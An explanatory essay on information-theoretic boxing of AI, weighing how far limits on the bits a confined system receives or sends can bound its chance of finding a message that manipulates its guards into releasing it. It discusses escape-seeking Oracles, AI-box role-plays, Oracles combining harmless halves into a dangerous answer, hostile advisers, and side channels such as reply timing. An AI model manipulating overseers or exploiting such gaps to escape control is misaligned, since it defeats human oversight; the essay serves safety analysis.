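# Describing a manipulative message and finding one: which cost can an information limit on AI bound?

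## What is the difference between describing a manipulative message and finding one?

Information-theoretic boxing is the idea of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe by limiting how many bits of information it receives or sends, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An obvious objection is that a message that manipulates the person guarding the system might be only a few words long, so even a tight limit would let it through. However, the system would also have to work out which words to send, and that can be very hard even when the message is short.

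It takes about 33 bits to state a ten-digit telephone number, because there are ten billion such numbers and the base-two logarithm of ten billion is 33.2. A stranger who wants to reach a particular plumber, and knows nothing about his number, may have to make ten billion calls. On average she will need about five billion, which would take nearly five thousand years at thirty seconds a call. With a directory she needs only one lookup and one call, even though the number is just as long.

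This example involves four quantities that people confuse when they talk about "how much information" a message takes. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to pick out a message, given a stated language and stated background knowledge. Here it is 33 bits, given that everyone concerned knows the message is a ten-digit number. *Evidence* means observations that carry information about the thing sought. For a manipulative message, that is information about how the target person responds to messages. Evidence is also measured in bits, and the directory entry supplies all 33. A *trial* is one attempt followed by feedback, which here means calling a number and hearing who answers. When the target is a person, the trial may be on that person or on a stand-in, such as a volunteer or a simulation.

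*Computation* is the work of turning evidence into a choice. It is easy to overlook because looking up a name takes so little of it. Suppose the directory lists a million subscribers in alphabetical order. A caller who knows the plumber's full name can find the entry in about twenty steps by repeatedly halving the remaining entries. A caller who knows only the plumber's street address has the same book, and so the same evidence, but may have to read all million entries.

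| Caller | Description length | Evidence | Trials | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No directory | 33 bits | none | up to 10 billion calls | hardly any |
| Directory and name | 33 bits | 33 bits | 1 call | about 20 comparisons |
| Directory and street address | 33 bits | 33 bits | 1 call | up to a million entries read |

*Search cost* is the evidence, trials and computation used to find a message that works. One can substitute for another, though not at a fixed rate. Someone who knows the first six digits of a ten-digit phone number has about 20 bits of evidence and at most ten thousand calls left to make. Calls also provide evidence, but very little. When no digits are known, a wrong number rules out one of ten billion possibilities, which is worth about one seven-billionth of a bit.

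The length of a message also doesn't determine how many trials it takes to find it. If any plumber will do, and ten thousand of the ten billion possible phone numbers belong to plumbers, someone dialing at random needs about a million calls on average, yet each plumber's number still takes 33 bits to state. Manipulation is probably more like this case than the search for one particular plumber, since several different messages may work on the same person. But in both phone searches, a wrong number doesn't affect later calls, whereas a person who notices a clumsy attempt at manipulation may be on guard against the next.

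### Short, given what?

Two theories define description length exactly, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) compares them. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory treats a message as a selection from a set of possible messages with known probabilities. If the set has N equally likely members, choosing one conveys log2(N) bits, which gives the 33 bits for the telephone number. The length and content of the messages make no difference. If sender and receiver have agreed that the message will be the full text of either *Hamlet* or *Othello*, one bit is enough to identify which play it is.

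The Kolmogorov complexity of a message is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the message and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. It applies to a single message, without the set of possible messages or their probabilities. The first billion binary digits of pi have a very short description because a fixed program can compute them given the number of digits, which takes about forty bits to specify. Most strings cannot be shortened this way, and at most about one in a thousand has a description ten bits shorter than itself.

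Grünwald and Vitányi show that a string's complexities in two general-purpose programming languages differ by no more than a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. The choice of language therefore matters less for long strings. But a translating program may run to many thousands of bits, far more than a 33-bit message, so the language must be stated when measuring the complexity of a short message.

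The conditional version of the measure matters most for manipulation. Grünwald and Vitányi define the conditional complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it when given some other string as input. If the input is the million-entry directory, specifying the plumber's number takes about 20 bits, enough to identify a line in the book. If the input also includes his name, only a small fixed program for looking up the number is needed.

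A manipulative message can seem to need very little information when the background behind it isn't counted. Suppose that the words "your brother forgave you" would get a certain guard to open a certain door. Picking out that sentence from an agreed list of a thousand takes 10 bits. But the message works only because of the guard's brother, their quarrel and the years of silence, and the 10 bits don't include any of that history.

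The accounting gives an absurd result if the free background includes a complete working model of the guard. A program of a few lines can then describe a successful message of any length, provided that one exists. The program goes through all possible messages in order, tries each on the model, and prints the first that gets the door open. This description is short and valid, but it doesn't supply the message, just as "the lowest number that rings in the plumber's house" identifies his number exactly without telling anyone what to dial. Running the program may take more trials on the model than any computer could perform, and somebody had to gather evidence about the guard to build the model.

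Kolmogorov's theory has a related gap. Every string has a shortest program, but no general method finds it, and no program can compute even its length for every string. This differs from the blind caller's problem because the string is already known and only its shortest description is missing. Still, the existence of a short description does not mean that someone can find it.

Evidence can be measured just as exactly. Its measure, *mutual information*, is the uncertainty about the thing sought before an observation minus the average uncertainty that remains after it. Mutual information is never negative, although a single observation can leave the observer less sure than before. A theorem called the data processing inequality strongly supports the case for boxing. It states that no calculation on an observation can increase the information the observation carries about something else. A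 cleverer reader of the directory can find an entry sooner, but she still can't find a number that isn't listed.

She may guess. Grünwald and Vitányi give a version of the theorem for individual strings in which a random computation can gain information by luck, but the chance of gaining d bits is at most on the order of 2^−d. For all 33 bits of a telephone number, that is about one in ten billion, which is also the blind caller's chance of reaching the right number on her first call.

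### Manipulation and persuasion

It is harder to tell whether a message has manipulated someone than whether a telephone call has reached the plumber, partly because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover all the cases. For a guarded AI system, the relevant sense is influence that gets round a person's judgement, which is closest to bypassing reason. Taken literally, that definition is too narrow to include nagging and guilt trips, whose targets see what is going on, but a looser reading is so broad that it covers dressing up for a job interview.

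Persuasion includes both manipulation and sound argument. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) say persuasion becomes manipulation when the influencer deliberately circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason. Their experiments at Google DeepMind show how hard it is to measure manipulation separately from other persuasion. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal, and others read information cards. The researchers then compared changes in belief and behaviour, including small commitments of money. They called the result "persuasive efficacy" because participants who changed their minds may have responded to honest facts as much as to tricks. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how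 often participants changed their minds.

Akbulut and colleagues add that most earlier work studied either persuasion or deception, and that research ethics rule out inflicting real harm on participants. Experiments on AI influence therefore mostly measure persuasion at modest stakes. They are indirect evidence about boxing, and the direction of the error is unclear. A message that bypasses someone's judgement might be easier to find than a good argument, since it need not be true, but it might be harder to find if it depends on a weakness only one person has.

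### Limits on what goes in and what comes out

The reason to count bits is that an AI system might be cleverer than the people in charge of it. The statistician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965 as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, and the philosopher David Chalmers builds on his description in *The Singularity*. Walls, locks and the absence of robot arms can do much to stop a confined system from acting directly, but they don't limit what it says to people. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong considers a confined system that only answers questions, and he regards social engineering, the manipulation of its keepers, as its most dangerous tool. It could offer them an end to disease, or play on their rivalries. He also cites role-plays in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played the confined system and talked his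 keeper into releasing him in three attempts out of five. Five games with ten dollars at stake are weak evidence about how real guards would behave, though Yudkowsky had only human intelligence to work with.

Designers can limit what a confined AI system sends out or what it takes in. An *output limit* caps the number or length of the system's messages. At the extreme, the system is an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". An *input limit* caps the information that the system has about the world or about people. Chalmers proposed a severe input limit in a 2009 talk, which the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009) summarises. The AI would be created inside a simulated world and given no external input, and observers would watch it without letting it discern their reactions. Chalmers called a system that lets no information out "impossible, or at least pointless",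 a remark that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats. A usable system has to let some information out, so the practical proposals set a budget of bits above zero.

Information limits are attractive because their guarantee holds however intelligent the system is. A human monitor, a filter for suspicious sentences or a course in resisting flattery depends on the overseers outwitting the system, which they may fail to do. By contrast, ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 messages, whoever writes them. Similarly, by the data processing inequality, a system given five bits of evidence about a guard can't get more than five bits of information about the guard from that evidence, however well it reasons.

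The overseers want to bound harm, but the arithmetic bounds only the number of bits. The same difficulty arises in computer science with the confinement problem, which Lampson posed in 1973 and which concerns how to stop a program from leaking the confidential data it works on. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a limit on the bits leaked need not limit the damage they do. If a few bits are enough to manipulate an overseer, the question is whether the box is useless or can still limit the discovery of those bits.

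Any ten-digit telephone number can be written in 34 bits, so a 34-bit output limit doesn't rule any of them out. But a prisoner with one call and no directory has a one in ten billion chance of reaching the plumber, however clever the prisoner is. With a directory, the limit on calls hardly matters. An AI system that has learned from a large body of human writing already has something like a directory of people in general. It is much harder to say whether that directory includes the guard, or whether the system could work out the guard's entry from the others.

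## Why can a very short message be enough to manipulate someone?

A guard at a locked door can open it or leave it shut. Someone who wants it open doesn't have to supply the key or explain how the lock works, because the guard already has the key and knows how to use it. The message only has to influence which of the two the guard chooses. The order "open" is the same length whether there is one prisoner behind the door or a thousand, so a message's length doesn't have to grow with its effect.

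### A prosecutor and a judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example in which a one-bit report sways a judge who reasons perfectly. The judge must convict or acquit each defendant. She gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whatever the truth. Both initially believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor can't lie, because the law requires him to report everything his investigation finds. But he chooses which tests to run and which questions to ask witnesses, and the judge knows what he chose.

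If the judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability p, convicting gives her an expected payoff of p and acquitting gives her 1 − p. She therefore convicts when p is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she has no preference, but in the model she convicts.) Without a report, her probability of guilt stays at 0.3, so she acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants.

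The prosecutor does better with an investigation that is too weak to clear every innocent defendant. Suppose it has two possible results, "guilty" and "innocent". It always gives "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and it also gives "guilty" for some fraction x of the innocent ones. By Bayes's rule, the judge who hears "guilty" then believes in the defendant's guilt with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

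The prosecutor wants the largest x that keeps this at 0.5 or above. That requires 0.7x to be at most 0.3, so the best x is 3/7, or about 43%. Out of a hundred defendants, the thirty guilty ones and thirty of the seventy innocent ones now get a "guilty" report, and the judge convicts all sixty.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Just verdicts per 100 | Information about guilt, per defendant |
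|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 0 bits |
| Uncovers the whole truth | 30 | 100 | 0.88 bits |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60 | 70 | 0.28 bits |

No investigation can make this judge convict more than 60% of the time. Her beliefs after the possible reports must average to the 0.3 she started with, and if she reached 0.5 more than 60% of the time, the average would be above 0.3.

The last column of the table gives the mutual information between the report and the defendant's guilt. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as he would by telling the whole truth, using about a third of the information. Capping what the judge could learn at 0.3 bits per defendant would not restrict the prosecutor.

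### One message for each action

Suppose the prosecutor could write long and varied reports, and two of them led the judge to convict. He could replace them with a single report and lose nothing. Her belief after reading the merged report would be a weighted average of her beliefs after reading each original. Convicting was her best choice at both of those beliefs, so it is still her best choice at any average of them. He can keep merging until one message is left for each action, and each message then amounts to a recommendation that the judge follows.

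A sender therefore needs no more messages than the receiver has available actions. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) gives a slightly tighter bound, which is the smaller of the number of actions and the number of states of the world that matter to the decision. One bit is enough to steer a person with two options, and ten bits are enough for a person with a thousand, however important the choice is.

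A limit can go below that number. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study senders who have fewer messages than they would like, such as a loan officer who must summarize everything she knows about a borrower as one of the bank's few grades. They prove that if a sender has k messages, one more raises her payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). A 33rd message therefore adds at most 6.5%, while a third could triple her payoff. Removing one message from a long list of permitted ones reduces a persuader's payoff very little, and a cap has to be very tight before each further cut is sure to matter.

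Persuaders can also get around a cap by handling many decisions together. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) gives the example of a firm that asks investors to approve many projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. A good project earns the investors 1 and a bad one loses them 7, so they approve a project only if they think it is good with probability at least 7/8. With one two-valued message per project, the firm can get 57% of its projects approved. The investors then allow it only half as many messages as projects. The firm gets 29% approved if it talks about half the projects and ignores the rest, and 33% if it sends one message about each pair. If each message depends on all the projects, the approval rate can approach 52% as the number of projects grows.

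The firm loses so little when its messages are halved because its best unrestricted report carries only about 0.69 bits about each project, and the halved channel still carries 0.5 bits. Similarly, a designer who halves a confined AI system's output can't assume that this halves its influence.

### Has anyone manipulated the judge?

The prosecutor influences what the judge gets to know, but if manipulation means bypassing a person's judgement, he hasn't manipulated her. She knows how he designed the investigation and why, and she draws the correct conclusion from every report. For Kamenica, a defining feature of this whole class of models is that receivers understand where their information comes from and respond to it rationally. The judge isn't even worse off on average, since she reaches a just verdict in 70 of 100 cases with or without the report.

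The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that short messages are safe. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender does at least as well in their model as in any other communication game between the same two parties. So if the judge reasons this well, no message, however long, can raise the conviction rate above 60%. But if she reasons badly and takes the word "guilty" at face value, the prosecutor can get all hundred defendants convicted by putting that same word on every file.

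A judge who knows that the prosecutor is free to write "guilty" whatever he finds learns nothing from the word and acquits everyone. In the original example, the report persuades the judge because the law makes the prosecutor honest and she knows it. The prosecutor must also know that her threshold is 0.5, which is evidence about the target and may be hard to get. The two of them have also agreed beforehand what the report's two possible values mean. None of this counts towards the length of the report.

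A confined system trying to get a guard to open a door may have no such understanding with the guard. It then has to write in a language the guard can read, and the information needed to state its message depends on how much of that language we take for granted.

### What fifty characters cost

The message "open the door your brother is waiting in the storm" is 50 characters long, including spaces. If every sequence of the 26 letters and the space is equally likely, each character takes log2(27), or about 4.75 bits. The whole message takes 238 bits, enough to pick it out from about 4 × 10^71 sequences of the same length. Nearly all of those are gibberish that a person who knows English would never consider.

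Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, estimated how much that knowledge is worth. He began with published tables of how often letters, pairs of letters, triples and words occur. To capture longer patterns, he showed people the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and had them guess the following characters one at a time, trying each until they got it right. In one typical run, the first guess was right for 79 of 102 characters. He used the number of guesses people needed to calculate upper and lower bounds on the number of bits per character. When the guesser had already seen a hundred characters of the passage, the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6.

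| Shared background | Bits per character | Fifty characters |
|---|---|---|
| The 27 symbols only | 4.76 | 238 bits |
| How often each symbol occurs | 4.03 | 202 bits |
| How often each pair occurs | 3.32 | 166 bits |
| How often each triple occurs | 3.1 | 155 bits |
| How often each word occurs | 2.14 | 107 bits |
| A reader's knowledge of English, plus the preceding 100 characters | 0.6 to 1.3 | 30 to 65 bits |

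Later work has largely supported these estimates. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, report that Cover and King lowered the upper figure only to 1.25 in 1978, when they had people gamble on the next letter. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, had language models play the game on web pages and other texts. With a hundred characters of context, the results on web text fell within Shannon's bounds. The number of bits per character kept falling slowly as the context grew to about ten thousand characters, so a sentence deep in a long conversation may take fewer bits than the same sentence near the start.

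A message takes more bits when no text comes before it. By Shannon's bounds, the first fifteen characters of a passage take between 23 and 37 bits, and a fifty-character message might take anywhere from about 45 to 110. These figures are averages for ordinary prose, and an odd sentence, or one that depends on an unusual name, takes more bits than an ordinary one of the same length.

Chalmers's AI, sealed inside its simulated world, has none of this background. For it, the sentence about the brother is one of 4 × 10^71 possible strings, and picking it out takes the full 238 bits. A system that has read a great deal of English needs fewer bits, closer to the figure in the bottom row of the table. The sentence and its effect on the guard are the same in both cases. The difference of roughly 170 to 210 bits comes from knowledge of English, which an input limit can withhold.

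Designers could accidentally weaken an output limit by adding a program that predicts English to the channel. Shannon pointed out that if someone guesses a passage letter by letter, an exact twin could reconstruct the passage from a record of the guesses, because the twin would guess the same way. A prediction program at the receiving end can reconstruct text in a similar way. If the channel carries plain letters, a limit of 65 bits allows thirteen characters. With a good predictor added to save bandwidth, 65 bits may be enough for a whole sentence. The predictor would even help a system that knows no English, since almost any string of bits it sent would be decoded as plausible English, though the system would still be far from finding a sentence that gets someone to take a particular action.

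### Permitting only short answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a low-bandwidth Oracle, an AI system that can only give answers from a list its designers permit. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The system may be arbitrarily intelligent, it values escape above everything else, and at least one of the outputs it could produce would eventually get it released. If it can say anything, it will produce that output. The designers therefore leave out of the list any answer that might lead to its escape. For a general-purpose list, they estimate the length K of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter ones. In the most extreme version, the system answers one question with "yes" or "no".

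K is hard to estimate. It depends on the question and on the background that the system and its readers share. If the overseers ask whether they should release the system, and they intend to follow its advice, then "yes" is a harmful message one bit long. If they ask whether a bridge will carry a certain load, neither answer is likely to lead to the system's release. Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that a "yes" or a "no" would lead to release, which is reasonable for questions like the one about the bridge. They warn most strongly against questions where naming an outcome makes it likely. If a trusted system predicts that one company's shares will perform best next week, investors may rush to buy them, which would help make the prediction come true.

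Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the system to maximize only the reward for its next answer. In the shares example, the overseers ask for a company, wait a week, and give a score from 0 if the chosen company did worst to 1 if it did best, which ends the episode. A system that maximized reward over many episodes might give answers that were each harmless but did damage together. Thirteen answers of 5 bits carry 65 bits in total, as much as Shannon's upper figure for the sentence about the brother. They would not spell out that sentence unless somebody decoded them, but thirteen investments or design decisions could add up to something the overseers would have refused if they had seen it whole.

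Besides counting bits, the design relies on the system optimizing only for its next score, and its designers might fail to build and train it that way.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second example shows that separate rewards don't solve the whole problem either. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward the first Oracle and shut it down before they run the second. But sometimes nobody can tell whether the first half is right until the second has arrived. Each Oracle can then supply half of a dangerous message, and both collect the reward for escaping when someone reads the two halves together.

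The designers had established that each of the 32 possible halves was safe, but this did not show that all 1,024 ways of combining two halves were safe. Two safe halves can be dangerous together, just as two chemicals can be safe on separate shelves but explode when mixed. The number of combinations grows quickly, to 32,768 for three such answers and more than a million for four. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that break down into small parts, each of which the overseers can verify before going on to the next.

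A cap of 5 bits on a single answer leaves only 32 possible answers, so the overseers can write all of them down before they switch the system on. They can read each one, show it to colleagues, and decide what they would do if the system gave it. They don't have to outwit the system, because they finish this work before it chooses anything. Nobody could do the same for fifty-character English sentences. On the lower of Shannon's estimates there are about a billion, which would take 34 years to read at one a second, and on the higher estimate it would take over a trillion years. But the overseers have to count everything the system can vary. If it can also choose among 32 moments to reply, the timing carries another 5 bits that aren't on the list.

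By checking the list, the overseers can confirm that no answer on it will charm or frighten them, but they can't learn which answer is true. If the question is which of 32 drugs to test on patients, the name of each drug is harmless to read, but a hostile system can still name the one that will do the most damage. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) includes yes-or-no answers among the possible restrictions on an Oracle, and similarly notes that answers that are hard to verify could serve a plan the user knows nothing about.

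*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a chess experiment to study this. A player gets advice from a program far stronger than she is, without knowing whether it is designed to make her win or lose. A typical position allows thirty or so legal moves, so a recommendation takes about 5 bits. The player can see every possible recommendation on the board, but she can still be misled. An obviously bad suggestion would give a hostile program away, so Miller and colleagues expect it to steer the game towards positions where a losing move looks good and fails only several moves later. To do that, it would have to predict which moves look good to people, as well as which ones are good. The paper reports no results.

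They also describe a simpler game in which following a suspect adviser makes sense. A prize lies behind one of N doors, and the player may open only one. If she guesses, she wins with probability 1/N. If she follows the adviser, she wins whenever it is friendly, so she should take its advice if the chance that it is friendly is greater than 1/N. With 32 doors, a 4% chance is enough. If the adviser is hostile, she loses only the small chance of winning that she would have had by guessing. But suppose there is also a bomb behind one of the doors. A random guess would find it once in 32 games on average, whereas a hostile adviser that knows where it is can send her there every time, using the same 5 bits it takes to name any door.

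## How many attempts does it take to find a short message that works?

A hostile adviser trying to send a player to the bomb has to guess if it doesn't know which door the bomb is behind. A system looking for a manipulative message also has to guess if it has no evidence about its target. Evidence gathered beforehand can shorten the search, but the system can also learn from its attempts.

Suppose every message the system can send is 20 bits long, which gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, candidates. Exactly one of them will get the guard to open the door, and after each trial the system learns only whether the door opened. It can't do better than trying the messages one by one without repeats. Since the right message is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the search takes (1,048,576 + 1)/2 trials on average, or about 524,000.

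*Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys problems of this kind, in which a searcher can learn only by trying candidates and seeing how each one does. The case with a single right answer and no partial credit is called Needle, after the needle in a haystack. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that no possible method can beat the average number of attempts for Needle. Each failure rules out only one candidate, so a more intelligent searcher has nothing extra to reason from.

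### What the guard's reaction gives away

The search is much shorter if the guard's reaction shows whether a message has more of its 20 bits right than the best one so far. The system sends any message, then changes the first bit and sends the result. If the reaction is better, it keeps the change; otherwise, it changes the bit back. It does the same with each remaining bit, and sends the right message within 21 trials. If the guard marked each bit right or wrong, two trials would be enough.

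In a well-studied version of this problem called OneMax, the searcher learns how many bits are right, much as a player of the board game Mastermind learns how many pegs are right. For a message of n bits, *Reducing the Arity in Unbiased Black-Box Complexity* (2012) reports that about 2n/log2(n) trials are enough when n is large, which is fewer than one trial per bit. This result depends on the searcher learning the exact score. Doerr and Lengler (2015), in *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions*, show that if the searcher learns only which messages did better, and can remember only a few of them, the number of trials must grow in proportion to n.

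This assumes that a half-right message gets a better reaction than an entirely wrong one. Telephone numbers don't work like that, since a caller with nine of the ten digits right still reaches a stranger. Manipulation may be somewhere in between. Suppose that 10 of the 20 bits pick one of 1,024 topics, the other 10 pick one of 1,024 ways to put it, and the guard flinches whenever the topic is right. The system can try topics until he flinches, then keep that topic and try different wordings. With that one hint, the search takes 1,024 trials on average, about one five-hundredth of the original figure.

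### How many messages work

The search is also much shorter if many messages work. If 1% of the candidates would open the door, the system needs about 100 trials on average, even if it learns from each failure only that the message didn't work. It has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 trials and a 99% chance within 459. In general, if M of N candidates work, the average number of trials is (N + 1)/(M + 1).

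| Messages that work | What each trial reveals | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | Whether the door opened | 524,288 on average |
| One | Also whether the topic was right | 1,024 on average |
| One | Whether the message was closer than the best so far | At most 21 |
| One | Which bits were right | At most 2 |
| 1% of the list | Whether the door opened | 100 on average |

The share of candidates that work is the *density* of effective messages. The number of trials a search takes depends on this density, not on message length, so if 1% of all 40-bit messages worked, the search would still take about 100 trials. The *blind success probability*, p0, is the best chance that a system with no evidence about its target has of producing an effective manipulation in one message. It equals the density when the system has no reason to prefer one candidate to another. In the table, p0 is 1% in the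 last row and about one in a million in the others.

The number of trials needed depends on what fraction of possible messages work and how much the system learns from each trial. If the shortest effective message is K bits long, a system that tries every K-bit message will find it within 2^K trials, provided that the guard reacts reliably and one attempt doesn't affect the next. Such a search may be feasible when K is small. But 2^K is only an upper limit, so the search may still be easy when K is large.

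The variety of possible targets also limits the average number of attempts needed. Suppose there are only eight kinds of guard, and the system has one effective message for each kind but no information about which kind it faces. If it tries the eight messages in random order, it needs at most 4.5 attempts on average, even if each message is a page long. More generally, according to Doerr, if a set of X messages includes an effective one for every possible target, the average is at most (X + 1)/2. This requires the system to already have the set, which someone had to discover.

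### Guessing a message and asking about it

In the game twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the others try to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. If each question halves the remaining possibilities, 20 questions are enough to pick out one item from 1,048,576. The message that would make the guard open the door is one item in a list of the same size, but finding it by pass-or-fail trials takes about half a million attempts on average. A player can ask whether the answer is in the first half of the list, but the guard won't answer that question, so each failed trial rules out only one message.

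*Entropy* and *guesswork* measure these two kinds of search. Entropy is uncertainty measured in bits. It equals log2(N) when N candidates are equally likely, and less when some are more likely than others. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) credits Shannon with a strategy for a searcher who can ask any yes-or-no question. On average, the strategy identifies the answer in at most H + 1 questions, where H is the entropy in bits. Guesswork is the average number of guesses a searcher needs when they must test candidates one at a time, starting with the most likely.

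Guesswork can be very large even when entropy is small. Suppose that one well-known message works on 99% of guards, and each of the rest responds to only one of the other 1,048,575 messages, all equally likely. The entropy is only 0.28 bits. Someone asking yes-or-no questions to identify the right message would ask about the well-known one first and would need up to 20 more questions only 1% of the time, for an average of 1.2 questions. Someone testing messages one at a time would need 5,244 guesses on average. Using a family of distributions like this one, Massey (1994) proved in *Guessing and Entropy* that guesswork can be arbitrarily large while entropy is arbitrarily close to zero.

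High entropy guarantees a high average number of guesses. Massey showed that if the entropy H is at least 2 bits, this average is at least 2^H/4 + 1. For 2^20 (about a million) equally likely messages, that gives about 262,000, half the true average. *Variations on a Theme by Massey* (2021) raises the bound to roughly 386,000.

Arikan (1996), in *An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding*, found that the square of the sum of the square roots of the probabilities tracks guesswork better than entropy does. Guesswork is at most this quantity, and at least this quantity divided by 1 + ln(N), where N is the number of candidates. In the example with the well-known message, the lower limit is about 720, the upper limit is about 10,700, and the actual guesswork is 5,244. *Reducing Guesswork via an Unreliable Oracle* (2017) explains that Arikan's result also covers a guesser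 who has first made a relevant observation.

If a confined system can send only a few messages, overseers most need to know its chance of success within that number. Neither measure gives that chance, and an average can make it look far smaller than it is. In the example the average is 5,244 guesses, but the first guess works 99% of the time, and a few unusual guards account for nearly all of the average. This can also happen when the entropy is higher. Suppose one message works on half of all guards, and each remaining guard responds to just one of 2^38 further messages, all equally likely. The entropy is 20 bits, the same as for a list of a million equally likely messages, and the average is 69 billion guesses, but the first guess still works half the time.

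### Answers that are often wrong

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so identifying a 20-bit message takes at least 20 of them. In general, the number of answers needed to find one of M equally likely candidates is at least about log2(M) divided by the maximum number of bits per answer. Doerr derives a version of this rule for answers that can take k different values. In OneMax, a 20-bit message can get any of 21 scores, so each answer carries at most 4.4 bits and the search takes at least four trials.

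This bound can be far too low. With pass-or-fail feedback, it gives about 20 trials, but the true average is 524,288. An answer carries a full bit only if "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Almost every answer in that search is "no", so the first one carries only about 0.00002 bits on average. The bound also leaves out the work of interpreting the answers. Doerr gives the example of finding the largest group in a crowd whose members all know one another. For 1,000 people, asking whether each of the 499,500 pairs know each other provides enough information, but no known method can quickly find the largest group from those answers for every crowd.

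Real reactions are also unreliable. A guard may flinch because his chair is uncomfortable, or keep a straight face when a message has hit home. Suppose the system can ask any yes-or-no question, but each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Each answer then carries at most

1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits. When p is 45%, this comes to 0.0072 bits, so identifying a 20-bit message takes at least about 2,800 answers.

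| Share of answers that are wrong | Most bits per answer | Least answers for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 45% | 0.0072 | about 2,800 |
| 49% | 0.00029 | about 69,000 |

When answers are barely better than a coin toss, the information in each one shrinks with the square of its advantage over the toss. If the share of wrong answers rises from 45% to 49%, the advantage falls from five percentage points to one, so the search takes 25 times as many answers. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) connects this to sending a message over a noisy telephone line, where the message is the right item's position in the list and each answer is one use of the line. Shannon's theory limits how fast information can get through, whatever method the sender and receiver use.

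A searcher can get fairly close to this limit. The obvious method is to ask each of the 20 questions many times and go with the more common answer. When 45% of answers are wrong, this takes about 7,600 answers to bring the overall risk of error to at most 1%, by a formula that Gu and Xu (2023) prove in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*. A better method is to keep a probability for every candidate, update all of them after each answer, and choose each new question so that "yes" and "no" are about equally likely. Gu and Xu show that the best method needs about 3,200 answers for the same 1% risk, although their formula is exact only in the limit of very long lists.

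These figures assume that wrong answers are equally common in both directions. Reactions to persuasion often don't fit that assumption, because most people ignore most messages. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) covers cases in which "yes" is rare even when it is correct. Suppose people say yes 4% of the time when the true answer is yes and 2% of the time when it is no. Because nearly all answers are no in both cases, each answer gives only about 0.0025 bits, and 20 bits take at least about 7,900 answers.

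### Messages that work some of the time

A message may work on the guard on some days and not on others. The searcher then has to compare success rates, and it usually can't ask about half the list at once. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a row of slot machines that each pay out with a fixed but unknown probability. In the version called *best-arm identification*, the searcher experiments for a while and then has to settle on one machine.

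*The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) describes the problem using biased coins. The searcher has n coins and can toss any of them in any order, then must name one whose chance of heads is within ε of the best, with at most a δ probability of error. An earlier method did this with a number of tosses proportional to (n/ε²) log(1/δ). Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that no method's toss count can grow more slowly than this in the worst case.

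The factor of n is there because tossing one coin gives no information about the others. The square is there because halving the margin of error for a coin takes four times as many tosses. Suppose one of the 1,048,576 messages works 60% of the time and the rest work 50% of the time. Testing every message a hundred times takes about 105 million trials and measures each success rate with a standard error of five percentage points, barely enough to tell 60% from 50%. If the best message worked only 55% of the time, the same precision relative to the gap would take about 420 million trials.

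The noisy version of twenty questions needed only about 2,800 answers, even though a "yes" was also ten percentage points more likely there when it was correct. Almost all of the difference comes from each question being able to cover half the list.

A searcher can save effort by dropping bad messages early. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that the number of tosses each coin adds to the search scales with the inverse square of its distance from the best coin. So a message 50 points worse than the best takes about a hundredth as many trials to reject as one that is five points worse.

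Knowing the success rates in advance helps surprisingly little. Mannor and Tsitsiklis consider a searcher that knows the full list of rates but not which coin has which. The average number of tosses still grows in proportion to n/ε². The searcher saves some tosses because it can stop once it has confirmed that a coin is good enough, without checking that none of the others is better. Similarly, a system might be certain that one message in a million works 60% of the time and still need to do almost the whole search to find it.

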